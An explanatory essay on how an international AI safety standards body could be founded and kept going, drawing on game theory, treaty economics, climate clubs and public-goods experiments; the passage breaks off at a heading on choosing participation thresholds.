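# Founding and Sustaining an International Standards Body for AI Safety

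## What an AI safety standards body is and why anyone would join one

A standards body is an organisation that writes agreed technical or procedural rules and keeps them up to date. Such rules set the size of shipping containers and govern how engineers check the software in nuclear reactors. An AI safety standards body would write safety standards, which are rules on how developers test, secure, report on or restrict AI systems so that the systems do less harm. On 15 September 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, its rivals in building the most capable AI systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

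Much of the formal work on AI standards takes place in three older bodies. SC 42 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42) is the AI subcommittee that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run jointly; ISO says it was created in 2017. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, also writes technical standards. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association whose standards arm produced the rules behind Ethernet and Wi-Fi.

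Members of a standards body pay fees, lend it their experts and, if they follow its rules, accept burdens that rivals outside it may avoid. The benefits in return depend first on the kind of standard the body writes.

### Three kinds of standard

A compatibility standard, such as Wi-Fi, lets products from different makers work together. An AI example would be a common format that lets one company's AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf) use another company's software. Each adopter gains from such a format, and gains more as others adopt it, so it needs little policing.

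A management-system standard sets out how an organisation runs itself, including who is responsible for risks, what staff record and how often managers review these arrangements. In its published work programme, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the parent committee of SC 42, lists ISO/IEC 42001 as the management-system standard for AI. A developer could be certified under such a standard and still release a dangerous model, because the auditor checks the developer's procedures rather than the model.

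Other safety standards cost whoever follows them money and mostly benefit other people. For example, a rule might require the developer of a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time) to delay release until outside testers have checked whether the model can break into computer networks. The developer would pay for the tests and lose some weeks of sales, while the hospitals and power companies whose networks stay up as a result would pay nothing.

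Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, drew a similar distinction based on incentives. People follow a "network standard" because they want to do what others do, as with telephones that can all call one another. An institution may have to set such a standard, but nobody has to enforce it. An "enforced standard" limits a harm that falls on outsiders, such as pollution. Each firm does best by ignoring the standard, so an institution has to check compliance and offer benefits available only to firms that comply.

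Cihon classes ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, as an enforced standard even though it is about procedures, because firms bear real costs to reduce harm to others. Certification could cost upwards of $100,000 per facility. His categories therefore do not match neatly with the division between management-system standards and safety standards. Who pays and who benefits is a better guide to a standard's type than its title.

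### Who the members are

The ITU's members are 194 states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025). ISO's members are national standards organisations, such as the American National Standards Institute and the British Standards Institution. The same report lists 48 participating members in SC 42. An engineer at an AI company takes part in SC 42 through one of these national organisations, which appoint the experts who draft the text.

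IEEE is easier to enter. When Cihon wrote, interested individuals could join one of its AI working groups by getting in touch, although only organisations with a paid corporate membership could help design its ethics certificates. Outside organisations can also become "liaisons" to SC 42, which lets them propose standards, comment on drafts and nominate experts, but not vote on the final text. ISO lists IEEE, the ITU and the Partnership on AI (a forum founded by leading AI firms) among the current liaisons.

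The organizations that join a standards body are often not the ones that would follow its standards. When the British Standards Institution votes for a draft, it takes on no duty to test any model. Any such duty falls on developers, who may not belong to a standards body at all. A body whose members are developers closes this gap, but it also lets companies write the rules for their own products. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to launch such a body without government oversight, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

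### Writing, adopting, certifying, enforcing

Writing a standard does not oblige anyone to follow it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty on technical barriers to trade, the *TBT Agreement*, defines a standard as a document from a recognised body "with which compliance is not mandatory". It uses the term "technical regulation" when compliance is mandatory.

The next step is adoption, in which a company commits to following the standard or a government writes it into law or its purchasing rules. Certification is a formal finding that a firm, product or country meets the standard. An independent auditor or a public agency can certify, and firms also certify themselves, though a regulator may take action against them later if the claim is false. These are separate jobs even inside ISO and IEC. Besides ISO/IEC 42001 itself, SC 42 took up a project on requirements for the bodies that audit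 and certify AI management systems, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1.

Enforcement means that those who fall short face a consequence, such as a fine, a lost contract or a withdrawn certificate. Proposals for AI bodies tend to be clearer about the earlier steps. The body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would set rules for reporting safety incidents, support third-party testing before release and accredit auditors, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, Li Jia's Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting. Those tasks cover writing standards and much of certifying, but how anyone would enforce the results was still undecided in September 2026.

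### Public goods, club goods and free-riding

A public good is a benefit from which nobody can be excluded, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. If frontier developers test their models well enough to prevent an AI-assisted attack on the world's banks, every bank customer is safer, including those in countries that joined no agreement and paid for no tests.

A club good is a benefit that many can share but that the club can withhold from non-members. One example would be a confidential database of newly discovered ways to defeat a model's safeguards, open only to developers who report their own incidents to it. Another would be a certificate that only compliant firms may display.

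Free-riding means benefiting from what others provide without contributing. A developer free-rides if it skips the expensive tests while its competitors' testing keeps the public calm and regulators patient. Members can also free-ride by joining, attending the meetings and quietly testing less than they promised. Game theorists often model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had all cooperated.

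A company can stay outside a standards body without free-riding. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and holds that each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Meta might test just as rigorously on its own. But without an agreed way to check, its competitors cannot easily tell whether it does, and suspecting that another company is testing less can be enough to make them test less too.

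A standards body usually produces both public goods and club goods. The safety that comes from compliance is largely a public good. Access to the database, certification and a role in drafting standards are club goods, which the body can use to reward members for complying. A large part of the problem is whether these benefits are valuable enough to motivate compliance.

### Founding, sustaining and the four combinations

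Founding means getting a first group of members to agree on a body and start it, and sustaining means keeping them paying, taking part and complying. A frightening incident or a well-timed summit may be enough to found a body, but not to fund its staff in year six, when the ministers who signed have left office and the tests have become more expensive. Making a body easy to found can also make it harder to sustain, since loose rules that are cheap to follow attract founders but leave them with little worth maintaining.

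There are two usual answers to both problems. One is a dominant sponsor, a single state or firm that bears most of the cost or can press others to join. At the start, the sponsor can pay for the secretariat (the body's permanent staff) and get reluctant parties to take part. Later, it can cover shortfalls and put pressure on members who stop complying. The body then depends on the sponsor's continued interest.

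The other reason to join is a material incentive, meaning money, market access, technology or freedom from penalties that depends on joining or complying. It also gives members a reason to stay if they would lose the benefit by leaving. The standards for 5G mobile networks show how strong such an incentive can be. A firm can earn a great deal from patents that end up in the standard, so firms with such patents needed no persuading to attend. Cihon cites an estimate that the American firm Qualcomm held about 15 per cent of 5G patents and Chinese companies about 10 per cent.

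The two answers combine in four ways.

| | **Material incentive** | **Little or no material incentive** |
|---|---|---|
| **Dominant sponsor** | *Sponsor with incentives.* One state pays most of the cost and opens its market only to firms that comply. | *Sponsor alone.* One state or firm pays for the staff and the testing; others join because it costs them little or because the sponsor presses them. |
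| **No dominant sponsor** | *Incentives alone.* Members share the cost, and each gains sales, contracts or royalties. | *Neither.* Members share the cost, and most of what they gain is safety that outsiders enjoy as well. |

The question is whether an international body that sets AI safety standards can get started and last under the conditions in the bottom right-hand cell, where no dominant state or firm sustains it and its members gain little money or market access by joining.

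The cells overlap, and reputation is especially hard to classify. Firms with an ISO 14001 certificate gain standing with environmental regulators. That standing is a material incentive if it leads to fewer inspections, but not if it brings only esteem. In practice, a firm may not know which it will get.

Members in the "neither" cell may still join because they want a say in rules that could later become law, or because they want the safety itself and think their contribution will bring in others. Cihon adds that joining can reassure competitors, since a laboratory that publicly commits to a specific standard gives them partial information about its internal practices. He also expects a shared framework to make further agreement easier, and cites the Vienna Convention, a framework for protecting the ozone layer that was followed by the binding Montreal Protocol.

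The ozone case is weaker support than it looks, though. Cihon recounts elsewhere in the same work that after the United States regulated ozone-depleting chemicals, the chemical company DuPont lobbied for a global ban because it wanted its foreign competitors under the same burden. Trust may have grown along the way, but the case doesn't show that trust would have been enough if a large state hadn't moved first and a large firm hadn't stood to gain.

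### The early case for using existing bodies

Much of the literature assumes that AI needs a new organisation. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts forty-nine proposals for one into seven models, and treats coordinating national policy and enforcing standards as separate models. It also describes more modest routes, such as adapting existing institutions, and warns that current trends often push states that way.

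Cihon, then a research affiliate at the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford, had made an early case for that route. ISO and IEEE already existed and had long experience in bringing disagreeing experts to a consensus, which in their procedures does not mean unanimity. Their standards were also widely adopted. By 2017, ISO 14001 had more than 360,000 certifications in 171 countries, and ISO 27001, on information security, had nearly 40,000 in 159. Cihon did not rule out a specialised treaty body like the one for civil aviation, and he noted that such a body could take over earlier standards if one were ever created.

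These figures count certificates and don't measure results. Cihon acknowledges that ISO 14001 has plainly not solved the larger environmental problems, and he thought this should temper expectations for AI standards.

Cihon's argument also relies on institutions outside the standards bodies to give voluntary standards some force. WTO rules require members to base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist and are suitable. Governments put standards into purchasing contracts, multinational companies require suppliers to meet them, and compliance can lower a firm's insurance premiums or protect it in court. Cihon preferred SC 42 to IEEE largely on these grounds. He found government regulations that made ISO standards compulsory but none that made IEEE standards compulsory, and nobody had yet tested whether the WTO rules would work for an IEEE standard.

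WTO rules put less pressure on countries to follow international standards for AI safety than for most goods. The rules do not require a country to regulate at all, and they allow it to depart from an international standard when urgent safety or national security problems arise. They cover products and the processes tied to them, not fundamental research, and scholars disagree on whether they apply to purely digital goods.

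Almost everything on Cihon's list is a material incentive, so his case belongs mainly in the "incentives alone" cell. It moves to "sponsor with incentives" when one large market sets the terms and companies find it cheaper to comply everywhere. He acknowledged that the market does less to spread a rule the further that rule is from an ordinary market transaction. For example, customers buying a product don't ask for the safety standard he proposed for AI research itself. It would begin as a checklist that researchers complete before they start work, and might grow into certification with real-time monitoring of who uses large amounts of computing hardware.

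He suggested that culture could encourage researchers to follow standards like these. Researchers who repeat a safety routine may come to treat it as a normal part of the job, and a laboratory that adopts an international standard accepts that outsiders have a stake in what it does. This is the only mechanism in his account that would need no sponsor or payment. He took it from the sociology of institutions and gave no example of it working for AI. He thought that a safety standard for basic research was unlikely to appear without a concerted effort by the AI community. In 2019, Google and Microsoft were the only leading AI organisations that took part in the American committee that feeds into SC 42, and none took part in the British one.

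## Theories of cooperation with and without a leading state

Economists and political scientists have argued for decades about whether states will contribute to a shared benefit when nobody can force them to. Much of the disagreement is over how much cooperation depends on one powerful state.

An example with invented numbers makes the positions easier to compare. Suppose 20 states can each comply with an AI safety standard. Each state that complies loses 4 points and gives all 20 states, itself included, 1 point each. If all 20 comply, each gains 20 points and loses 4, ending up 16 ahead. But a state that complies alone gains 1 and loses 4, ending up 3 behind. Complying leaves a state 3 points worse off however many others comply: if 12 others do, it gets 12 points by not complying and 13 − 4 = 9 by complying. This is a prisoner's dilemma with 20 players, so no state complies and every state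 gets 0.

### The case for a leading power

The economist Mancur Olson described one solution to this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from the shared benefit to provide it whatever the others do. Suppose one of the 20 states has so many banks and power stations at risk that it values its own compliance at 6 instead of 1. It gives up 4 to comply, so it comes out 2 ahead and would comply without a treaty. The other 19 states each gain 1 without contributing.

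In 1973, Charles Kindleberger applied this reasoning to the world economy. He argued that international economic stability was a public good, and that states would supply too little of it unless a dominant state took on the job. This seemed to fit two periods of unusually open trade and payments, the late nineteenth century under British dominance and the mid-twentieth century under American dominance. The argument became known as hegemonic stability theory, which Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, described as the view that strong international regimes (agreed sets of rules and procedures) develop more easily when one state holds most of the power.

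Two periods are weak evidence for a general rule, and scholars have disputed much of the history. The sponsor in the example also achieves little, since it supplies only its own compliance out of a possible 20 states. Paying a second state to comply would cost it at least 3, but it would gain only 1 if it values another state's compliance as everyone else does. To get more than its own contribution, the sponsor would have to press others to comply at their own expense.

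Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, distinguished a "benevolent" version of the theory, in which the leader provides the benefit for everyone, from a "coercive" version, in which it makes others contribute. The difference matters to weaker states. The political scientist John Conybeare argued that a dominant state may have the most to gain from exploiting them, though Joanne Gowa replied that concern for its long-run reputation could hold it back.

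A sponsor can also lose interest. Suppose its companies come to see safety tests as a handicap against foreign rivals, and the value it puts on its own compliance falls from 6 to 3. Complying would now leave it worse off by 1, so it stops. Nothing has changed for the other 19 states, which were not complying anyway, so no state now complies. A sponsor is therefore more reliable for founding a body than for sustaining it.

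### A small group in place of one leader

Snidal pointed out that both versions of the theory assume states cannot act collectively. If a few of them can, they may be able to do the leader's job together.

In the example, at least five states must comply together for each of them to gain. Each then receives 5 and gives up 4, a net gain of 1, even if none has a special stake in the outcome. But each would prefer to stay outside if the other four still complied, because it would then receive 4 and give up nothing.

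A minimum-participation clause, under which an agreement binds its members only once a stated number have joined, can remove that option. Suppose the clause requires five members and exactly five have signed. If one withdraws, the agreement lapses and everyone gets 0. Each of the five is therefore pivotal, and gets 5 − 4 = 1 by staying and 0 by leaving.

The clause gets a body started but does not help it grow. The 15 outsiders receive 5 each without contributing, five times a member's net gain. A sixth state would get only 6 − 4 = 2 by joining, so it stays out. Together the 20 states gain 80, a quarter of the 320 they would gain if all complied.

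A higher participation threshold promises each state more but is less credible. If the clause requires all 20 states to join, any refusal blocks the agreement, so each state chooses between a payoff of 16 and 0. But if one state refused, the other 19 would each be 15 ahead if they dropped the clause and continued, and the state that refused would get 19 without joining. A state that expects this does better by refusing. A threshold of five is more credible because, after one refusal, the remaining four would only break even by continuing.

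A small group of powerful states also needs a way to hold its own members to their agreement. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* proposes that several great powers can act together as a "group hegemon", but only under an institution that shapes how they behave. Without one, it argues, the leaders face the usual obstacles to cooperation, including mistrust, unreliable information and the temptation to break promises.

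### What holds the group together afterwards

A minimum-participation clause deals with joining, but a member can still sign, wait for the agreement to take effect and then skip the tests. Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) offered a reason members might comply anyway. It argued that states that expect to deal with one another repeatedly can keep cooperating even after a dominant power has declined.

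Suppose the five members decide each year whether to comply, and all know that a single defection will end cooperation for good. A member that complies gains 5 − 4 = 1 every year. A member that defects gives up nothing and still benefits from the other four, so it gains 4 that year and 0 every year after.

Which is better depends on the discount factor, written δ, which is the weight a state gives to a benefit next year compared with the same benefit now. At δ = 0.9, a gain of 1 next year counts as 0.9 today. Complying for ever is then worth

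1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + … = 1/(1 − δ).

Defecting is worth 4, and complying is worth 1/(1 − δ), where δ is the weight a government gives next year's benefit relative to this year's. Members therefore comply if 1/(1 − δ) is at least 4, which means δ is at least 0.75. A government that gives next year's benefit less weight than that will defect.

Larger groups look even safer by this calculation. With n members, a complier earns n − 4 a year and a defector earns n − 1 once, so the condition becomes δ ≥ 3/(n − 1). For all 20 states the threshold is only about 0.16, because each state has much more to lose.

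Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, explains why this is too hopeful. The calculation assumes that the members will carry out their threat, but in practice they can renegotiate. If one of the five defects, all five lose 1 a year for as long as the punishment lasts, so they would all do better to forgive the defector and start again. A member that expects to be forgiven has little to fear from defecting. In a group of 20 the threat is weaker still, because 19 states would each have to give up 16 a year to punish one.

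Barrett's examples are environmental, and he notes that the parties to the Montreal Protocol renegotiated it several times in about ten years. He finds that when parties can renegotiate, a group of three or more may be unable to sustain full cooperation. So 0.75 is better read as the minimum patience five members need when everyone believes the threat, and real members would probably need something besides patience.

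### Treaties that enforce themselves

No court can force a state to keep a treaty, so a treaty has to give its members a reason to stay. Barrett calls a treaty self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies such treaties with two models, one of them a repeated game that allows for renegotiation. In both models, when many countries share a resource, the treaty does little better than no treaty.

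A chapter published by the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, works through one of Barrett's models for ten identical countries that share a pollution problem. Each country chooses how much to cut its pollution, which is more realistic than a choice between complying and not complying. A country's net benefit is

wQ − cq²/2,

where Q is the total cut by all ten countries, q is its own cut, w = 10 and c = 0.25. The first term is what the country gains from cleaner air, whoever pays for it. The second is the cost of its own cuts, which rises steeply as they get deeper.

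A country acting alone cuts until the cost of one more unit, cq, equals its own gain, w. With w = 10 and c = 0.25, it cuts 40 units. Countries that sign a treaty also count what their cuts are worth to one another, so each member cuts 80 units if two countries sign, 120 if three sign, and 400 if all ten sign.

| **Countries in the treaty** | **Each member earns** | **Each outsider earns** | **All ten earn together** |
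|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

With two countries in the treaty, a third loses nothing by joining, because it earns 4,600 either way. A fourth would earn 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out, so it stays out and the treaty has only three members. Their cooperation raises all countries' combined earnings from 38,000 to 57,200, and this increase is about 12 per cent of the gain from full cooperation.

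The treaty holds because members respond to one another. If one leaves, the others make smaller cuts, which also harms the country that left. This penalty is milder than the one in the minimum-participation clause, and it weakens as the number of countries grows, because one departure then makes little difference to the rest.

The number three depends on this particular formula. Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, stable treaties can have anything from no members to full membership. However, in Barrett's model large treaties form only where cooperation adds little. He later argued more generally that the more there is to gain from cooperating, the harsher the penalties needed to stop free-riding, and the less credible those penalties become.

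A treaty that every state joins can still fail, though less visibly. If the 20 states water down their safety standard until complying costs 0.1 and benefits every state by 0.1, each state breaks even on its own compliance and should be easy to persuade to sign. With all 20 complying, each ends up 1.9 ahead, instead of 16 under the full standard. Barrett describes this as free-riding inside the treaty, since all the states join but do too little. He also warns that states' high compliance with the treaties they sign is not reassuring, because they may be signing only what they would have done anyway. Full membership is therefore weak evidence that an AI safety body is doing much.

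### Benefits for members and penalties for outsiders

The surest way to enlarge the group in the example is to add a club good, a benefit that only members receive. Without one, joining leaves a state 3 worse off, so the benefit must be greater than 3 to make joining worthwhile. If it is 3.5, a state gains 0.5 by joining whatever the others do, so all 20 join and each ends up 19.5 ahead. A penalty of 3.5 on outsiders would give states the same incentive to join.

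In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) tested a penalty of this sort in a computer model of climate policy. Members of his club would keep the carbon price at or above an agreed level and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff is an "external" penalty because it reduces non-members' gains from trade rather than withdrawing cooperation on climate. Withdrawing that cooperation would also hurt the members imposing the penalty, whereas a small tariff makes them slightly richer in his model.

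Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff rate. With no tariff, no region joined a climate club at any carbon price. In one of his examples, the other high-income countries join a club with a carbon price of $25 a ton. Joining them would cost the United States $8.2 billion a year if there were no tariff, but would leave it $44.1 billion a year better off than staying out if outsiders faced a 4 per cent tariff.

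The model also shows the risk of asking for too much. With a target carbon price of $25 a ton, a 3 per cent tariff was enough to capture all the available gains. With a $100 target, some regions stayed out even when the tariff was 10 per cent. At medium tariff rates, the global average carbon price was lower than with a $50 target because too many regions preferred to pay the tariff. An AI body with fixed benefits to offer could have the same problem if it made its tests much more expensive.

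These simulations make the generous assumptions that outsiders do not retaliate and that governments agree to rewrite trade law to allow the tariffs. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, cautioned that strong trade restrictions may lack both credibility and legitimacy. The same doubt applies to the trade restrictions proposed for AI. The Montreal Protocol is one encouraging precedent. It threatened outsiders with trade sanctions, and when Russia looked likely to break the rules, the other parties hinted at restricting trade with it, which Barrett reports worked. He thinks the threat was believable mainly because the parties feared that production of ozone-depleting chemicals would otherwise move to countries outside the treaty.

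A club's penalty often depends on how many members impose it, which makes a club harder to found than to sustain. Suppose each member of the AI safety body can impose a loss of 0.25 on every outsider. With four members, a state loses only 1 by staying out but would still lose 3 by joining. The next state gains by joining only once there are more than 12 members. After that, all the remaining states join and no member wants to leave. Barrett makes the same point about trade sanctions, under which each state wants to join only if enough others do.

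Nordhaus admitted that there were "no clear answers" to the question of how a climate club would begin. It might start with a grand conference or with a few countries that invite others. His figures suggest that a large enough economy could also start the club alone, acting as the leading state. Under a 2 per cent tariff, the United States would gain $23 billion a year as the only member, because its market is large enough for it to profit from the tariffs it charges.

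### Why compatibility standards are easier

A compatibility standard has a built-in benefit that only adopters receive. Suppose the 20 states are considering a common format for AI agents, with the same numbers as before. Adopting it costs 4, and an adopter gains 1 for every state that uses the format, itself included. The only change is that a state that doesn't adopt the format gains nothing from it.

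That single change removes free-riding. When all 20 states use the format, each is 16 ahead, and one that abandons it drops to 0, whereas a state that stops complying with the safety standard goes from 16 to 19. Adoption of the format can still start slowly because the first few adopters lose money. Once four states use it, each additional state gains by joining.

Game theorists call this a coordination game. Barrett complains that scholars routinely confuse it with the prisoner's dilemma. Some conclude that free-riding hardly matters because many international problems are coordination games. The success of a standard like Wi-Fi shows that firms and governments can agree on technical rules without a leading state, but it is much weaker evidence that they would keep paying for tests that mainly protect other people.

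States that want a common standard can still disagree about which one to adopt. Suppose companies in ten of the states already build their products around format A, and companies in the other ten around format B. Adopting the home format costs 4, and switching to the foreign one costs 8. If everyone uses A, each A state is 16 ahead and each B state 12. If everyone uses B, the gains are reversed. If they fail to agree, each format has ten users and every state is only 6 ahead. All 20 states therefore do better with either common format than with a split, but each gains most when its own format is chosen.

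Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that states negotiating over international communications could usually reach the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no state can gain unless another loses. In his view, they disagreed about which point on it to choose, and national power decided the outcome. No state could settle radio frequency allocation or telecommunications alone, so states created international rules, which changed as power shifted. In radio broadcasting and satellite observation of the Earth, power was lopsided and states shared no basic principles, so no common rules emerged.

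A losing side usually has reason to accept the result. If the ten B states abandoned format A together, their payoff would fall from 12 to 6. But if switching to A had reduced their payoff by 15, using A would leave them with only 5, and they would do better to keep B. Two rival standards would then survive, each backed by a bloc of states.

Drezner's *All Politics Is Global* (2007) presents a theory of international regulation based on whether the great powers agree. In this theory, a state's power comes from the size of its market, which made the United States and the European Union the great powers in 2007. Domestic interests shape what regulation each government wants, and groups that would find it expensive to change their practices oppose agreement. If the great powers agree, Drezner expects effective global rules. If they do not, the result may be rival standards, as in his example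 of genetically modified organisms.

In an essay for Cato Unbound (2007), Drezner called an agreement among the great powers a "necessary and sufficient condition" for effective global governance on any issue. This strong claim would mean that five middle-sized states could found an AI safety body and comply faithfully, yet still govern very little outside their own borders. Snidal's small group could govern effectively, in this account, only if it included the largest markets.

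Drezner also describes "sham standards". According to the legal scholar Kal Raustiala in Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007), these are rules so loose and ambiguous that they have no real effect. They resemble the watered-down treaty that everybody signs. Governments can easily fall back on them when they want to announce an agreement but cannot settle what it should require.

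### AI safety as a public good

Most of this theory comes from work on trade and the environment. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues applied it to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and several partner organisations. They argue that states, like developers, have reason to spend too little on safety. A government may hesitate to fund safety if it suspects that a competitor is spending the same money on offensive systems. The paper sets out a research agenda and contains no new data, and not all of its many authors endorsed every point.

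The paper usefully separates different ways of producing safety. Some safety depends on the total of everyone's efforts, as in the 20-state example. The paper suggests that agreed methods for assessing AI systems could work like this, with many countries contributing and as few as possible letting developers escape the rules.

Other kinds of safety depend on the weakest link, because a dangerous model released anywhere can do harm everywhere. If each of the 20 states gained its 20 only when all of them complied, none could free-ride. Each would get a net gain of 16 by complying and 0 by refusing, so it would comply if it trusted the rest to do the same. But one state's refusal or incompetence would wipe out the benefit for all 20. The natural response is to help struggling states, and penalties would add little.

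Some safety advances need to be discovered only once, such as a better method of proving that a program behaves as intended. If the discovery costs 4 and is worth 1 to every state, no state will fund it alone, but 20 states splitting the cost would pay 0.2 each. A shared research budget may be easier to sustain than a shared duty to comply, since members can at least see whether the money has arrived.

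Blomquist and colleagues also discuss Olson's privileged group. A great power might enforce safety standards for its own reasons and thereby protect everyone else, while keeping its technological lead. But they warn that great powers acting separately may alarm one another and race harder, which would undo some of the benefit.

They call their most distinctive point the "safety-capability paradox". Work that makes AI safer often also makes it more capable, or needs very capable AI to carry it out. Better methods for seeing how a model reaches its answers could help inspectors, but also help engineers build a more powerful and riskier model. A state may therefore refuse to share safety methods with a rival even if it wants the rival to be safe.

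If complying in the example means disclosing methods worth 2 to competitors, the full cost rises from 4 to 6, and five members would lose 1 each. The group would need seven members to come out ahead, and all seven would have to accept the disclosure. The entanglement can also lower the cost of complying. If safety work makes a product more reliable and earns the developer an extra 3.5, the developer will do it without any agreement. The drawback is that companies can describe ordinary product improvement as safety work.

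Some safety work can be separated fairly cleanly from capability work, including testing protocols, incident response plans, documentation standards and shutdown mechanisms. Research on making advanced systems follow human intentions is harder to separate, and one proposal is to handle the inseparable parts through trusted intermediaries or selective disclosure. An international body would probably find it easier to begin with the separable work, although that may not be what matters most for the most capable systems.

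### Where the example does not fit AI

The 20 states are identical, and each contributes equally to the danger. In reality a handful of companies in a few countries build frontier models, which should reduce free-riding. Nordhaus shows, under simplified assumptions, that the ratio of countries' effort without any agreement to the ideal effort equals the sum of the squares of their shares of the world economy. This ratio is 10 per cent for ten equal countries and about 12 per cent for the actual world. For two equal powers it would be 50 per cent, because each would suffer half of the harm it caused.

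Members of a small group can also carry out threats more easily. Barrett's objection to the repeated game, that members will renegotiate instead of punishing, applies to groups of three or more, so a bargain between two AI powers would largely avoid it. Nordhaus suggests that the 2014 climate agreement between the United States and China may have been a small coalition of this kind.

A sensible minimum-participation clause would name the states that have to join, or set the share of frontier development that members must host. If the clause only counted members, five states with no frontier developers could bring an agreement into force and make almost nobody safer. Either rule would give each state whose membership it requires a veto over the body's founding.

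States' stakes also differ. Suppose two of the 20 states host all the frontier developers and bear the entire cost of 80, or 40 each. If both comply, every state still receives a benefit of 20. The two developer states would each lose 20 overall and would refuse, while the other 18 would each gain 20 without paying anything. To get the developer states to comply, the 18 would have to pay them more than 40 in total, or a little over 2.2 from each of the 18.

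Paying states to comply is worth the money, but it creates a new free-rider problem over who pays. The FAO chapter finds the same pattern in wildlife protection, where tropical countries bear most of the cost and richer countries receive most of the benefit. Barrett found that payments under the Montreal Protocol shifted the difficulty from getting rich countries to cut emissions to getting them to pay poorer countries. For AI, the payments would often run from poorer states to richer ones, which few governments would defend at home. But if the states developing AI expect to suffer most from an accident, they could have reason enough to comply unpaid, as Olson's privileged group would.

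Perhaps the most damaging assumption is that everyone can see who complies. A factory's output is hard to hide for long, but a developer can report a test it never ran properly, and Blomquist and colleagues list verification among the unsolved problems. Suppose the five members in the repeated game take two years to notice a defection. The defector now earns 4 in each of those years, and members comply only if 1/(1 − δ) is at least 4 + 4δ. This simplifies to δ² ≥ 0.75, so the discount factor must be at least 0.87 instead of 0.75. If they take four years, the minimum rises to 0.93. A company that expects to pull decisively ahead within a few years is unlikely to be that patient.

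Secrecy also makes members-only benefits less effective. A state that joins and then secretly skips the tests keeps the benefit and saves 3. If the body catches and expels half of all cheats, the benefit must be worth more than 6, rather than 3, to make compliance the better choice. Barrett argued that a treaty strong enough to keep states from staying out will also keep its members honest without further measures, but that holds only when other members can see the breach. For an AI body, spending on inspection may do more to keep members compliant than spending the same amount on making membership attractive.

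All of these calculations also assume that governments add up their own costs and benefits correctly and act on the result. Nordhaus acknowledges that he leaves out ideology, party politics and short-sightedness. He also leaves out generosity and a sense of fairness, which could make people cooperate more than the calculations predict. Experimenters have tested these motives by having people play such games for real money.

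## Laboratory experiments on founding institutions

Economists test these theories with the public-goods game, in which each player in a group receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a shared fund. The experimenter increases the fund and divides it equally among all the players, whether or not they contributed. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by contributing nothing.

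Players in public goods games often start out fairly generous and then mostly stop contributing. In one version of the game in Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl's *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009), average contributions fell from 12.4 points out of 20 in the first round to 0.7 in the twentieth. The paper examines whether players would prevent this decline by voluntarily setting up an organisation against free-riding.

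### Whether players bind themselves

The players, at the University of Amsterdam, stayed in the same groups of four for 20 rounds and each received 20 points per round. They first said whether they were willing to join an organisation whose members had to contribute all 20 points to a shared fund. The willing players then learned how many others were willing and voted on whether to form the organisation, which required a unanimous yes. Members shared a cost of 2 points. Outsiders could keep their points and still collect from the fund.

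Each point in the fund paid every player 0.4 points in one treatment and 0.65 in the other. If nobody contributed, everyone earned 20 points. The earnings below assume that outsiders contributed nothing.

| **Return per point** | **Players willing to join** | **Each member would earn** | **Each outsider would earn** | **How often they went ahead** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3 | 23.3 | 44 | 23% |
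| 0.4 | 4 | 31.5 | – | 69% |
| 0.65 | 2 | 25 | 46 | 38% |
| 0.65 | 3 | 38.3 | 59 | 37% |
| 0.65 | 4 | 51.5 | – | 91% |

Groups formed an organisation in 43 per cent of rounds at the lower return and in 61 per cent at the higher one. Most of these organisations (83 per cent at the lower return and 68 per cent at the higher) included all four players. When one player held out, the other three usually voted against forming the organisation, although each of them would have earned more than 20 by going ahead.

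In the 20-state example, a threat to abandon the agreement unless everyone joined was hard to believe, but many of these players carried it out. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this to fairness, since people dislike paying while someone else earns nearly twice as much for doing nothing.

Players may also have refused in order to get the holdout to join in the next round, since the same four people met 20 times. They lost less by refusing than the table suggests, because players made some voluntary contributions even without an organisation. At the lower return, these contributions left them with about 22.5 points each, compared with 23.3 in an organisation of three. At the higher return, however, they lost nearly 5 points by refusing, and three willing players still refused more often than not.

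The chance to form an organisation more than doubled average contributions at the lower return, from 5.0 to 10.6 points. At the higher return it raised them only from 12.4 to 14.1, an increase that could be due to chance. Players at the higher return whose attempt to form an organisation failed contributed 8.5 points on average, less than players who never had the option. That difference is only marginally significant, but it raises the possibility that a failed attempt to found a body leaves cooperation worse than before.

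### Letting players choose the threshold

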